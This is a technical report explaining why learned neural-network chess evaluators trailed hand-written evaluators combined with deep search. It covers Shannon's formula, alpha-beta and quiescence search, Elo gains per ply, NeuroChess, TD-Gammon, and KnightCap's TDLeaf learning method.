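# Why neural networks that judge chess positions long trailed traditional search engines

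## How chess engines evaluate and search, and the two gaps to explain

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. For most of the history of computer chess, strong engines had two parts, an evaluator and a search. The evaluator, or evaluation function, scores a position without trying any moves, as a person might glance at a board and judge that White is slightly better. The search tries moves, replies, and replies to those replies, and uses the evaluator to score the positions where it stops. Programmers wrote the evaluator by hand, deciding which features of a position mattered and usually how much each one counted. An engine that combines a hand-written evaluator with a deep search is called a traditional engine.

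Neural networks offered another way to build an evaluator. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. With enough positions and results, a network might learn what makes a position good without anyone having to write it down. Researchers were trying this in chess by the early 1990s, but for more than twenty years their programs lost to traditional engines.

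People have offered four main explanations for why the networks trailed. The networks may have missed tactics, the short forcing sequences of captures, checks and threats that abruptly change a position's value. The game records they learned from may have misled them. They were slow to compute, which left less time for search. Finally, the networks and training methods of the day may have been too weak. Comparing these explanations requires knowing what an evaluator does, what search adds to it, and how much a little more search helps.

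### Scoring a position

The basic design goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, offered this evaluator as an illustration:

s = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

The formula adds a few weighted features to a count of material. The program calculates s for each side, and the evaluation is White's s minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. The king has a value of 200 only so that losing it outweighs everything else.

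Engines usually report scores in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. Suppose White has a rook against Black's knight, but also has one isolated pawn and six fewer legal moves than Black. Shannon's formula gives +200 for the material, −50 for the pawn and −60 for the moves, a total of +90 centipawns.

Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and thought that experiments should settle the weights. He even considered a higher-level program that would change the weights according to the results of the machine's games, though none of the methods he could think of seemed practical. Later programmers kept the form and made the list of features much longer. The free engine Stockfish, as Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, describe it, used a hand-coded evaluator of this kind up to version 11, with terms for the placement and activity of the pieces and for the phase of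 the game. (Later versions use a small neural network.)

Shannon left forks, discovered checks and pins by a less valuable piece out of his list of features because he thought a program would handle these better by trying out the moves. He meant the evaluator to cover slow, lasting advantages and the search to cover tactics.

In some games, an evaluator is enough for perfect play. Nim, where players take matches from piles, has an exact rule for whether a position is won or lost. A machine can use the rule by trying each legal move and picking the one that leads to the best position, and Westinghouse built and exhibited such a machine. Nobody has such a rule for chess, so chess evaluators make mistakes, and engines search to make up for them.

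### Minimax and alpha-beta search

Engine programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Shannon drew a small tree two plies deep, in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluator scores the nine resulting positions from White's side. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the minimum over its three replies. In Shannon's drawing these minimums are +1, −7 and −6, and White chooses the move worth +1. This procedure, called minimax, works to any depth by alternating minimums and maximums.

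The tree grows so fast that searching it is difficult. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. Six plies, or three moves by each side, then lead to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Shannon assumed 30 moves per position and got about a billion. At one microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, his computer would have needed more than 16 minutes for each move.

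Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as minimax while skipping most of the tree. In the same small tree, the search starts by finding that White's first move is worth +1. If the first Black reply it tries to the second move scores −7, it can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 there and White has a move worth +1 elsewhere. If the reply worth −6 also comes up first after White's third move, the search scores five positions instead of nine. To do this, it tracks two bounds called alpha and beta, which are the score one side is already sure of and the score the other side can hold it to.

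The savings depend on trying good moves first. If the best move comes first at every node (a node is one position visited during the search), the number of final positions is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where W is the number of moves per position, D is the depth in plies, and the brackets round up and down. Marsland credits the proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. Three moves and two plies give the five positions of the small tree. With 35 moves and six plies the formula gives 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749, which is about one position for every 21,000 that minimax would score. Or, to put it in terms of depth, a computer with time for 1.9 billion positions gets about six plies out of minimax and eleven out of perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

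The formula also implies that, in the best case, each extra ply multiplies the work by the square root of 35 on average, or roughly six. An evaluator that takes six times as long therefore makes the search about one ply shallower in the same amount of time.

No real engine has perfect move ordering, since that would require knowing the best moves beforehand, but engines get close. They search to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the shallower search. They also keep a large table of positions already searched. Marsland measured several such techniques on a standard set of test positions and found that together they brought the search close to the theoretical minimum at odd depths.

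Modern engines also use shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta, can miss the best move. Stockfish searches moves that look unpromising less deeply and extends lines that look important, so the depth it reports is only nominal. Maharaj and colleagues ran Stockfish 14 on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed position, in which White can force mate in 30 plies. Stockfish found the mate only at a nominal depth of 37, probably because the solution includes a sacrifice and the engine searches sacrifices later and less deeply than other moves.

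### Why the search cannot stop in the middle of a capture

Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. If the search stops right after the capture, the evaluator scores the position at +100 centipawns because White is a pawn ahead. One ply later, Black's pawn takes the queen and the score falls to −800, since White has won a pawn and lost a queen (1 − 9 = −8). The evaluator's weights and count are correct, but the first score is misleading because the search stopped in the middle of an exchange.

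Shannon made this point in 1950, writing that formulas like his apply only in "relatively quiescent positions". His example was an exchange of queens, in which White is a queen ahead for one ply. He considered adding terms to the evaluator for exchanges in progress but decided it was better to follow the captures to the end. He also sketched a stopping rule, under which the search continues until the position is stable, though never past ten moves or so. A position is unstable if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if more pieces attack a piece than defend it, or if certain checks are possible.

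Engines now do this with a quiescence search. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the engine continues with captures only (some programs add checks and pawn promotions) until the position is calm enough to score. At each step the side to move may instead accept the current score, so neither side has to make a bad capture. In the example, Black can leave the queen alone, which scores +100 for White, or take it, which scores −800. Black takes it, so the queen's capture of the pawn gets a score of −800 and White plays something else.

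This only partly solves the problem. Marsland noted that the quiescence searches of the time handled forks and mate threats poorly. An engine can also delay a loss beyond the depth it searches instead of avoiding it, which programmers call the horizon effect. In one of Marsland's examples, Black is about to lose a queen to a bishop along a diagonal. Black can block the line with a pawn and, when the bishop takes it, block with another. After eight plies Black has lost four pawns and will still lose the queen, but an engine searching only that far may evaluate the queen as safe.

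Inside a traditional search, a learned evaluator, like Shannon's formula, scores positions after the quiescence search has resolved the captures. Without any search, it has to account for the recapture itself, from a board on which White is a pawn up.

### What an extra ply is worth

Chess players and engine programmers express strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts that the stronger one will score, per game,

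E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool of players would change no prediction, so a rating means something only within the pool where it was earned. A program rated 2,500 from games against people on a website and another rated 2,500 on a list of computer opponents might be hundreds of points apart in a direct match. Many claims about the strength of neural networks in chess rely on comparing ratings from different pools.

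Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran the classic experiments on search depth with Belle, the special-purpose chess computer he built with Joe Condon. By 1980 Belle could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson had Belle play against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. Heinz (2000) reports in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that each extra ply was worth an average of 246 Elo points at depths of three to eight plies. A second experiment with Condon, at four to nine plies, gave 217. Other teams later got about 200 with their own programs.

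These large numbers were consistent with tournament results. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied for first place with Chaos, a more selective program, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing chess knowledge.

But Thompson's matches were only 20 games each. If one side scores 15 out of 20, the best estimate of its lead is about 190 points, and the 95 percent range runs from roughly 40 to 480. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments could pin down the size of the gain, or show whether it shrank with depth. Heinz then played thousands of games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time:

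| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
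| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain per ply falls by half because the deeper side wins fewer games and draws more, while its losses hardly change. The decline is statistically well supported, although Heinz could not say exactly how steep it is. The results come from one program playing itself, and it was unclear at the time how well rating differences from self-play carry over to other opponents. Even so, the seven gains add up to about 880 points, a very large difference in strength from depth alone.

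The best-known product of this approach is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, searching 200 million positions per second on average, more than a thousand times Belle's speed. Its evaluator, the standard for a learned one to beat in the late 1990s, was hand-written, and its designers set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its win to several factors, including the chips, the parallel search, searching important lines more deeply and the complex evaluation function.

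### Playing without search, and the two gaps

This report discusses two kinds of neural network. A value network does the same job as a hand-written evaluator. It takes a position and predicts the result of the game, for instance as a number between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, had a single network with both outputs. It combined this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree towards promising moves and averages the evaluations it finds there.

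Plaskett's Puzzle shows what a policy looks like and how it can go wrong. Maharaj and colleagues also tried the corrected puzzle on Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero. Its policy gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4 percent and a losing capture 15.8 percent. Leela then spent 92.5 percent of a 60-million-position search on the capture and never found the mate. But once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the rest after 5.5 million positions, compared with around 500 million for Stockfish.

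A program can also use a network without a search tree. With a policy network, it runs the network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. With a value network, it runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that scores best for the side making it. That takes one pass per legal move, or 30 to 35 in an average position. Both methods count as searchless play.

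Trying every legal move is, strictly speaking, a search one ply deep, and Shannon described it as the simplest strategy one could base on an evaluator. Playing well this way is difficult because the program never looks at the opponent's replies. With Shannon's formula, it would take the defended pawn with the queen, because the position right after the capture scores +100. A network that plays decent chess without looking at replies is doing something his formula was not designed to do.

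Two gaps separate neural networks from traditional engines, and people often confuse them. The search gap is the difference in strength between a network playing without search and an engine that searches. This gap is expected, because looking even a few plies ahead makes an engine much stronger. Its size is more interesting, because it shows how much of a search's work a network can do in one pass.

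The evaluation gap is the difference between a learned and a hand-written evaluator inside the same search, so a lack of search cannot explain it. The gap was real, since early learned evaluators lost even when paired with a search.

The evaluation gap can be measured by letting two programs search the same number of nodes or by giving them the same amount of time. In alpha-beta's best case, a learned evaluator that takes 36 times as long as a hand-written one searches about two plies less deeply in the same time. On Fritz's figures, dropping from seven plies to five loses 328 points, and dropping from twelve to ten loses 185. The learned evaluator has to be better by that much to make up for the lost depth. A network that wins at equal nodes but loses at equal time is too slow. If it loses at equal nodes, it judges positions less well, and the possible causes are its training data, its training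 method and the network itself.

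## NeuroChess, 1994: learning from grandmaster games and final results

In the early 1990s the best evidence that a neural network could learn to judge positions came from backgammon. Gerald Tesauro reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that a small network at IBM had learned by playing against itself and had come close to the level of the best human players. Sebastian Thrun tried much the same method on chess in 1994, which he described in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*. His program, NeuroChess, kept the search from GNU Chess, a free engine that researchers often used as a benchmark, but replaced the hand-written evaluator with a network. NeuroChess lost most of its games against the original GNU Chess.

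### Learning from the next prediction

The result of a game is hard to learn from because it comes so late. If White wins in 40 moves, some of those moves were probably bad, but the result doesn't show which. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by training the evaluator on its own later scores. Positions usually get easier to judge as the game nears its end, so the score a move or two later should be a slightly better estimate than the current one, and training shifts the earlier score towards the later one. Only the last position's score is trained directly on the result, but over many games the result's influence spreads back towards the opening.

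Tesauro's rule for changing the network after each move was

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's prediction at move t, and w stands for its weights. The difference in brackets is how much the prediction changed in one move. ∇Y(k) is the direction of change in the weights that raises prediction k fastest, and α is a small constant that keeps each adjustment small. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. At 0 only the latest prediction changes, and at 1 every earlier prediction in the game gets the full correction. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

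TD-Gammon began with random weights and played both sides of each game. On each turn, the network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best score. Early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. One network had 40 hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) and received only the raw positions of the checkers as input. After 200,000 games, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games using hand-made features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

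Adding the same features to the self-taught network made it stronger than any previous backgammon program. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version that searched two plies lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

### Why backgammon suited the method

Several researchers tried to repeat TD-Gammon's success in other games, mostly with disappointing results. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001) reviewed the proposed explanations in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*. One is speed, since TD-Gammon needed so little search that it could play several hundred thousand training games.

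The dice also help, because they push the program into positions it would not have chosen. Chess has no dice, and a program that always plays the move it rates highest tends to play very similar games against itself. Tesauro warned that such a program might develop "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself.

The chance of winning also changes more smoothly in backgammon than in chess. Moving one checker by one point usually changes it only a little, since the dice average out small differences. With perfect play, a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn by one square can change the result.

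Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too much for master-level play. The program still played at that level because the positions it was choosing between looked alike, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount and ranked them correctly. In chess, similar-looking positions can differ in value by a queen, depending on whether a pawn defends the square where the queen has just captured.

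Baxter and colleagues gave another reason, which was that shallow search is good enough against humans in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so the tree has several hundred branches per ply and people probably can't look far ahead either. Chess players can look further ahead, and Baxter and colleagues noted that a chess program searching only one ply would lose most games to any reasonable opponent and learn to score every position as lost. They thought reliable tactics in chess needed deep search, which needed a fast evaluator, and that this ruled out neural networks.

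### How NeuroChess learned

Thrun knew about the smoothness problem and gave the network a list of 175 features instead of the raw board. Hans Berliner, a veteran of computer chess, had supplied the features. The evaluator, which Thrun called V, turned these 175 numbers into one score for White.

V learned towards these targets:

target for the final position = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss

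target for any earlier position s(t) = γ · V(s(t+2)), with γ = 0.98

If the network scores a position at +0.50 and then, after one move by each side, scores the new position at +0.80, the target for the first position is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. Training therefore raises the first position's score from 0.50 towards 0.784.

The discount factor γ shrinks the target at every step, so a win 40 moves away is worth 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. This favors quicker wins. In theory, a game with only three possible results shouldn't need a discount, but Thrun found that learning failed completely without one. Random errors in the evaluator feed into its own targets and can seriously disrupt learning.

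The rule also has a useless solution: scoring every position as zero satisfies it everywhere except at the end of the game, and final positions make up a tiny part of the data. To keep the network from settling on this solution, Thrun made it learn 20 times faster from final positions than from the others.

A larger worry was how many games the training would take. Thrun's example was a knight fork, where an enemy knight attacks the king and queen at once, so the king has to move and the queen is lost. A network that learns only from scores and results is given 175 numbers describing the position and the fact that it turned out badly. Neither shows that the cause was the queen's place relative to the knight and not the number of weak pawns. The network can learn this only from statistics over many different forks, and chess has a great many patterns of this kind.

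Thrun's remedy was a second network, M, which predicts the features of a position two plies later. M learned from 120,000 expert games before V's training began. Thrun then used M to estimate how much each feature of a position ought to affect its score:

slope of the target at s(t) ≈ γ · (slope of V at s(t+2)) · (slope of M at s(t))

The last term measures how much each current feature affects the features two plies later, and the middle term measures how much those later features affect the score. Suppose a fork lowers M's forecast of the number of queens by 0.9, and V gives 0.5 for a queen. The slope for the fork is then 0.98 × 0.5 × (−0.9), or about −0.44, so the fork lowers the score. Weak pawns don't affect whether the queen is lost, so that loss adds nothing to their slope. Training fits V to both the target scores and these slopes, so each position supplies a slope estimate for every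 feature as well as a target score.

This is a clever way to get more out of each game, but M was also trained on expert games, and experts seldom allow forks that lose a queen.

For each training game, NeuroChess took a random number of moves from a grandmaster game and then finished the game by playing itself. Thrun wanted to avoid spending most of the training on lopsided positions, such as those where one side is a queen and a rook ahead. Jay Scott (2000), who had read part of Thrun's thesis, reports in *NeuroChess* that learning from self-play alone failed.

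### Results against GNU Chess

In the main test both programs used GNU Chess's search to the same depth of two plies. Both evaluators also worked from GNU Chess's original features, so the comparison was mostly between two ways of combining the same information. Thrun ran the test with and without M, and ran it again with GNU Chess searching four plies. The table breaks the running totals into stages:

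| Games | Wins at equal depth, without M | Wins at equal depth, with M | Wins against depth 4, with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 35 (7%) | 13 (3%) | 0 |
| 501–1,000 | 38 (8%) | 72 (14%) | 1 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 57 (11%) | 50 (10%) | 2 |
| 1,501–2,000 | 60 (12%) | 80 (16%) | 5 |
| 2,001–2,400 | 49 (12%) | 101 (25%) | 3 |
| Total | 239 (10%) | 316 (13%) | 11 (0.5%) |

At equal depth NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU Chess. It improved during training, and the version with M won a quarter of its last 400 games. If it lost all the others, it was then about 190 Elo points behind GNU Chess, and any draws would narrow the gap. In Thompson's experiments, an extra ply was worth more than 200 points to Belle. So by the end of training, the evaluation gap at equal depth was no bigger than the gain one more ply could give.

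Oddly, the test left out quiescence search, so both programs had to score positions in the middle of exchanges. Thrun had trained V only on quiet positions. It is hard to say which program this hurt more.

When GNU Chess searched two plies deeper, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400 games. Thrun estimated that a large network took about 100 times as long to compute as an optimised linear evaluator like GNU Chess's. If each extra ply takes about six times as long to search, a program that is 100 times slower searches about two and a half plies less deeply in the same time. The real loss would have been somewhat smaller, because a slow evaluator doesn't affect the time an engine spends generating moves and doing other work. Even so, the results of a match at equal time would probably have been much closer to the last column of the table than to the one beside it. Thrun hoped that special neural network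 chips would solve the speed problem.

### The queen in the centre

Thrun published one of NeuroChess's wins, a game in which both sides searched three plies plus captures. NeuroChess, playing White, moved its queen out on move two and into the centre of the board on move three. It brought out a knight on move ten, after moving the queen three times and the king once. It then won a pawn, traded pieces sensibly, promoted a pawn and gave checkmate on move 67. Thrun thought it had learned to protect its pieces, exchange them and guard its king, but called its openings "incredibly poor".

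The training data caused the early queen moves. About 90 percent of that version's training positions came from expert games. When a grandmaster puts a queen in the centre, it is usually safe there, and central queens were correlated with winning in the database. NeuroChess therefore learned that a central queen is good.

The correlation between central queens and winning was real, but it came from games in which grandmasters had chosen to put the queen there. An evaluator inside a search also has to score central queens that no grandmaster would allow, including those the opponent is about to chase with knights and bishops. The training data contained hardly any of these, so a network could fit the expert games perfectly and still misjudge such positions.

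More self-play removed the error. When NeuroChess chose its own moves, it put its queen in the centre at bad moments, and its scores fell a few moves later. Temporal-difference learning could then lower the score for an exposed queen. But self-play requires a search for every move of every training game, and Thrun reported that the training time rose drastically.

In *Learning to Play Board Games using Temporal Difference Methods*, Wiering, Patist and Mannen (2005) report that learning from one recorded chess game took about half a second. They estimated that a self-play game with search would have taken at least five minutes, or about 600 times as long. In the seven hours they spent on 50,000 recorded games, they could have played about 80 games of self-play.

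They also compared self-play with watching an expert in backgammon, where it was practical to generate games both ways. On a scale where 0.5 means parity with their expert program, a network that played itself scored 0.36 after 1,000 games and 0.46 after 10,000. A network that only watched the expert play scored 0.16 and then 0.43, so it learned more slowly but nearly caught up. Watching probably works less well in chess, because dice put even backgammon experts into bad positions, and chess has no dice to force grandmasters into them.

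### Weak openings and too few games

Thrun doubted that more self-play would be enough to fix the openings, and thought it unclear whether a method like this would ever produce good ones. Temporal-difference learning passes information back from the end of the game to the opening one step at a time, and some is lost at each step. Different positions can have the same features, so the network can't always tell them apart. It also can't give an arbitrary value to every combination of features, so each target is an approximation based on earlier approximations. After 40 such steps, little of that information may remain.

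Backgammon gives some reason to doubt this diagnosis. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, so the opening is just as far from the result, but TD-Gammon's openings were good enough to change how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", or leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured a safer play, and within a few years slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

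A plainer difference between the two programs is that NeuroChess learned from 2,400 games, while TD-Gammon's first strong network needed 200,000. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon picked up elementary tactics in its first few thousand games and subtler ideas only after several tens of thousands. NeuroChess's training ended within that first stage, and chess is a harder game than backgammon.

Thrun told Scott that progress was still "rather steep" when the experiments ended, which fits the jump in the last 400 games. Scott was less optimistic. Because the program played both good moves and absurd ones, he suspected that its design lacked something, perhaps something that longer training would not supply.

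### Fifty thousand recorded games

About a decade later, Mannen and Wiering used many more games in *Learning to play chess using TD(λ)-learning with database games*, and dropped self-play to save time. They trained seven evaluators on 50,000 recorded games each, then replaced the hand-written evaluator in TSCP, a deliberately simple open-source engine by Tom Kerrigan, with each of them. The seven new versions and the original played a tournament of ten games per pairing, searching two plies deep with extensions for captures and checks.

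The inputs made a large difference. All the evaluators received general features such as material, mobility and pawn structure. Some also received the squares of the kings and pawns, and some the squares of every piece. "Three networks" in the table means separate networks for the opening, middlegame and endgame:

| Evaluator | Inputs | Tournament score (of 70) | Against the hand-written evaluator |
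|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, kings and pawns | 311 | 51.5 | 7–3 |
| One network, kings and pawns | 311 | 42 | 6–4 |
| Three networks, general features | 71 | 39.5 | 6–4 |
| One network, general features | 71 | 39 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Linear, kings and pawns | 311 | 37.5 | 6.5–3.5 |
| Hand-written | – | 34.5 | – |
| Three networks, all pieces | 831 | 20.5 | 2.5–7.5 |
| One network, all pieces | 831 | 15.5 | 3–7 |

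These learned evaluators finally beat a hand-written one inside the same search, and the best of them took only seven hours to train on an ordinary PC. But the hand-written evaluator was weak. The linear evaluator, a weighted sum like Shannon's, beat it too, and Mannen and Wiering took this as a sign that the hand-written function used inferior features. Ten games are also too few to tell a 7–3 result from luck. And since the programs searched to equal depth, the networks' slowness did not hurt their results.

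The two evaluators that took the position of every piece as input came last. Tesauro had expected something like this. In backgammon, a simple weighted sum over the raw board already plays better than a typical human beginner, and a network can build on that. In chess, a piece's value on a given square depends much more on the other pieces. A network with 831 inputs and 80 hidden units has more than 66,000 weights, and Mannen and Wiering thought it needed many more training games.

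The single networks again often brought the queen out too early. Mannen and Wiering put this down to the mobility feature, since a queen in the centre has many moves, and found that separate networks for each stage of the game placed their pieces better. They also noted that a program that learns only from recorded games of other players can't find out what is wrong with the moves it prefers.

A smaller experiment shows the same bias in counting material. Mannen and Wiering trained a network only on the difference in the number of each kind of piece, with +1 as the target for a win. After 40,000 games it scored an extra pawn at 0.196, an extra rook at 0.569 and an extra queen at 1.135, which is higher than the target for a win. Strong players resign when they lose a queen for nothing, so such positions were rare in the training games and the network had to extrapolate. Sacrifices misled it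 in the opposite direction, because when a player gives up pieces to force checkmate, the network learns from a game in which the side with more material lost.

Exchanges caused a further difficulty. Material swings briefly during a queen trade, and learning from successive positions of the game adds these swings to the training targets as noise. Wiering and colleagues pointed to TDLeaf, which learns instead from the positions at the end of the search's best line, where the captures are usually over.

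## KnightCap, 1998: learning the evaluation inside the search

Thrun trained NeuroChess on positions that occurred in games, but a program that searches mostly uses its evaluator on other positions, the ones where its search stops. In the late 1990s Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, at the Australian National University, built KnightCap, a chess program whose training took this into account. They reported in *KnightCap* that the program's rating on an internet chess server rose by about 500 points in 308 games.

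KnightCap's evaluator was a weighted sum, like Shannon's, but with many more features. KnightCap therefore tests the training method and the training games separately from the neural network. The AlphaZero paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) mistakenly calls the evaluator a neural network.

### TDLeaf: training on the end of the best line

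The method is called TDLeaf, because the final positions of a search tree are its leaves. It works in four steps:

1. At each of its turns, the program searches and finds its best line, in which both sides play the best moves the search can find for them.
2. It stores the position at the end of that line and its score. Minimax passes this score up the tree unchanged, so it is also the search's score for the position on the board.
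3. After the game, it works out how much the stored score changed from each turn to the next. The result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) serves as the last score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the score of each stored position moves towards the scores that came after it.

If x(t) is the position stored at turn t, J is the evaluator and w stands for its weights, the update is

d(t) = J(x(t+1)) − J(x(t))

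w ← w + α · Σ ∇J(x(t)) · [d(t) + λ·d(t+1) + λ²·d(t+2) + …], summed over all turns t before the last

This is ordinary temporal-difference learning, as in TD-Gammon, except that x(t) is the position at the end of the best line, not the position on the board. ∇J, λ and the learning rate α mean the same as in Tesauro's rule.

Baxter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tree three plies deep. White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and White has two answers to each reply. The eight final positions score 3, −9, −5, −6, 4, 2, −9 and 5. White picks the higher score in each pair, which leaves 3, −5, 4 and 5. Black then picks the lower score in each remaining pair, which leaves −5 if White plays the first move and 4 if White plays the second. White plays the second move, so the tree is worth 4.

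That 4 is the score of the fifth final position. A slight change to any of the other seven scores would leave the tree's value at 4, so TDLeaf adjusts the weights using only the fifth position. If two lines tie for best, the program picks either one.

KnightCap first used a tanh curve to squeeze its scores into the range from −1 to +1, so that an extra pawn in an already won position would make little difference. A one-pawn lead became 0.25 and a four-pawn lead became 0.77. Suppose the tree above gave a score of 0.77 at one turn, and the next three turns gave 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. The changes are −0.52, 0 and −0.20. With λ at 0.7, the value KnightCap used, the correction for the first position is −0.52 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.49 × (−0.20), or about −0.62.

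The evaluator scored that fifth position too high for White, so the update lowers the weight of every feature that helped White there. If White had one rook on the seventh rank, the bonus for such rooks falls by about 0.06 pawns at KnightCap's learning rate of 1, which is a large step for one position in one game.

### Why the position matters for tactics

Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to capture Black's queen in return. White is a queen down on the board, but the search plays out the recapture and finds that material is level. Training the evaluator to give the board position a level score tends to lower the value it assigns to a queen. TDLeaf trains it on the position after the recapture, where neither side has a queen and a level score is correct.

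The evaluator then only has to learn to score calm positions, because the search has already played out the captures, as it does for a hand-written evaluator.

Baxter and colleagues tested this by repeating their main experiment with one change. KnightCap still chose its moves with a deep search, but it trained on the positions on the board instead of those at the ends of the search lines. Its rating rose by 200 points in 300 games, compared with 500 points for TDLeaf, and it peaked lower. *TDLeaf(lambda)* attributes the difference to the two sets of positions being substantially different. In backgammon, neither method improved on a network that had already learned by searching one ply.

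Quiescence search also mattered for a program by Don Beal and Martin Smith, who had published essentially the same method in 1997. The program learned piece values by playing itself. Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, found that with a one-ply search and no quiescence search, it learned slowly and erratically and never settled on stable values. Smith thought the program played too badly to turn an advantage into a win, so the results of its games carried little information. This differs from the explanation about calm positions, and both factors may have contributed.

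### From 1650 to 2150 in 308 games

For the main experiment, Baxter and colleagues set every weight to zero except the values of the pieces, which were 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. They put the program on the Free Internet Chess Server under the name WimpKnight to play fast games against people and other programs. After 25 games without learning, its rating was 1650, about the level of a decent club player. Its search kept it from making short-term tactical errors, but it was "positionally completely ignorant".

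Then they turned on TDLeaf. After three days and 308 games, KnightCap's rating was about 2150, the level of a human master. Their companion paper on TDLeaf gives 2110 for the same number of games. Each rating has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the gain is uncertain by about 140 points either way, but it is far too big to be luck. Two repeat runs ended at a similar level, though one took nearly twice as long, partly because the program had too little memory for its first 500 games.

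KnightCap's 500-point gain may overstate how good the method was, because some of it was probably easy to get. With all its positional weights starting at zero, the program had no preference among moves that kept material level, so almost any sensible preference would help. Smith found that even random preferences help. A version of his program with random values for having each piece on each square scored 71 percent against a version with zeros, a lead of about 155 points.

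The initial piece values gave KnightCap a bigger head start. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight equal to the value of a pawn, KnightCap began with a rating of about 1250 and, in the best of three attempts, reached only 1550 after more than 1,000 games.

KnightCap stopped improving at a rating of around 2150, mainly because it had no opening book (a stored list of good opening moves) and kept playing the same weak lines. After the researchers added a book it could learn, it played at 2400 to 2500 on a different server, the Internet Chess Club. Ratings there ran 200 to 250 points higher, which accounts for most of the increase.

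### Learned weights against hand-written ones

KnightCap's programmers also chose a set of weights by hand. On the Internet Chess Club, the version with these weights rated perhaps 50 to 100 points below the learned one. Each rating had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the two may have been equally strong.

Both versions used the same search and features and ran at the same speed, so only the weights differed. For a weighted-sum evaluation, learning had at least matched the programmers. In checkers, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) found in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* that learned weights could compete with the best hand-tuned ones in Chinook, a world-class program.

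These results weaken one explanation for why early networks failed, that temporal-difference learning could not find good weights for chess. It could find them if it had useful features, sensible starting values and the right positions to learn from. It was still unclear whether the method could do the same for a network, which has to build its own features.

### Opponents who blunder

When a program learns from games against other players, their blunders can distort its evaluation. Suppose KnightCap's score is +0.1, its opponent leaves a rook hanging, and the score jumps to +0.8. The update formula would raise the score of the earlier position towards +0.8, and KnightCap would learn to score similar positions as if the opponent were about to lose a rook.

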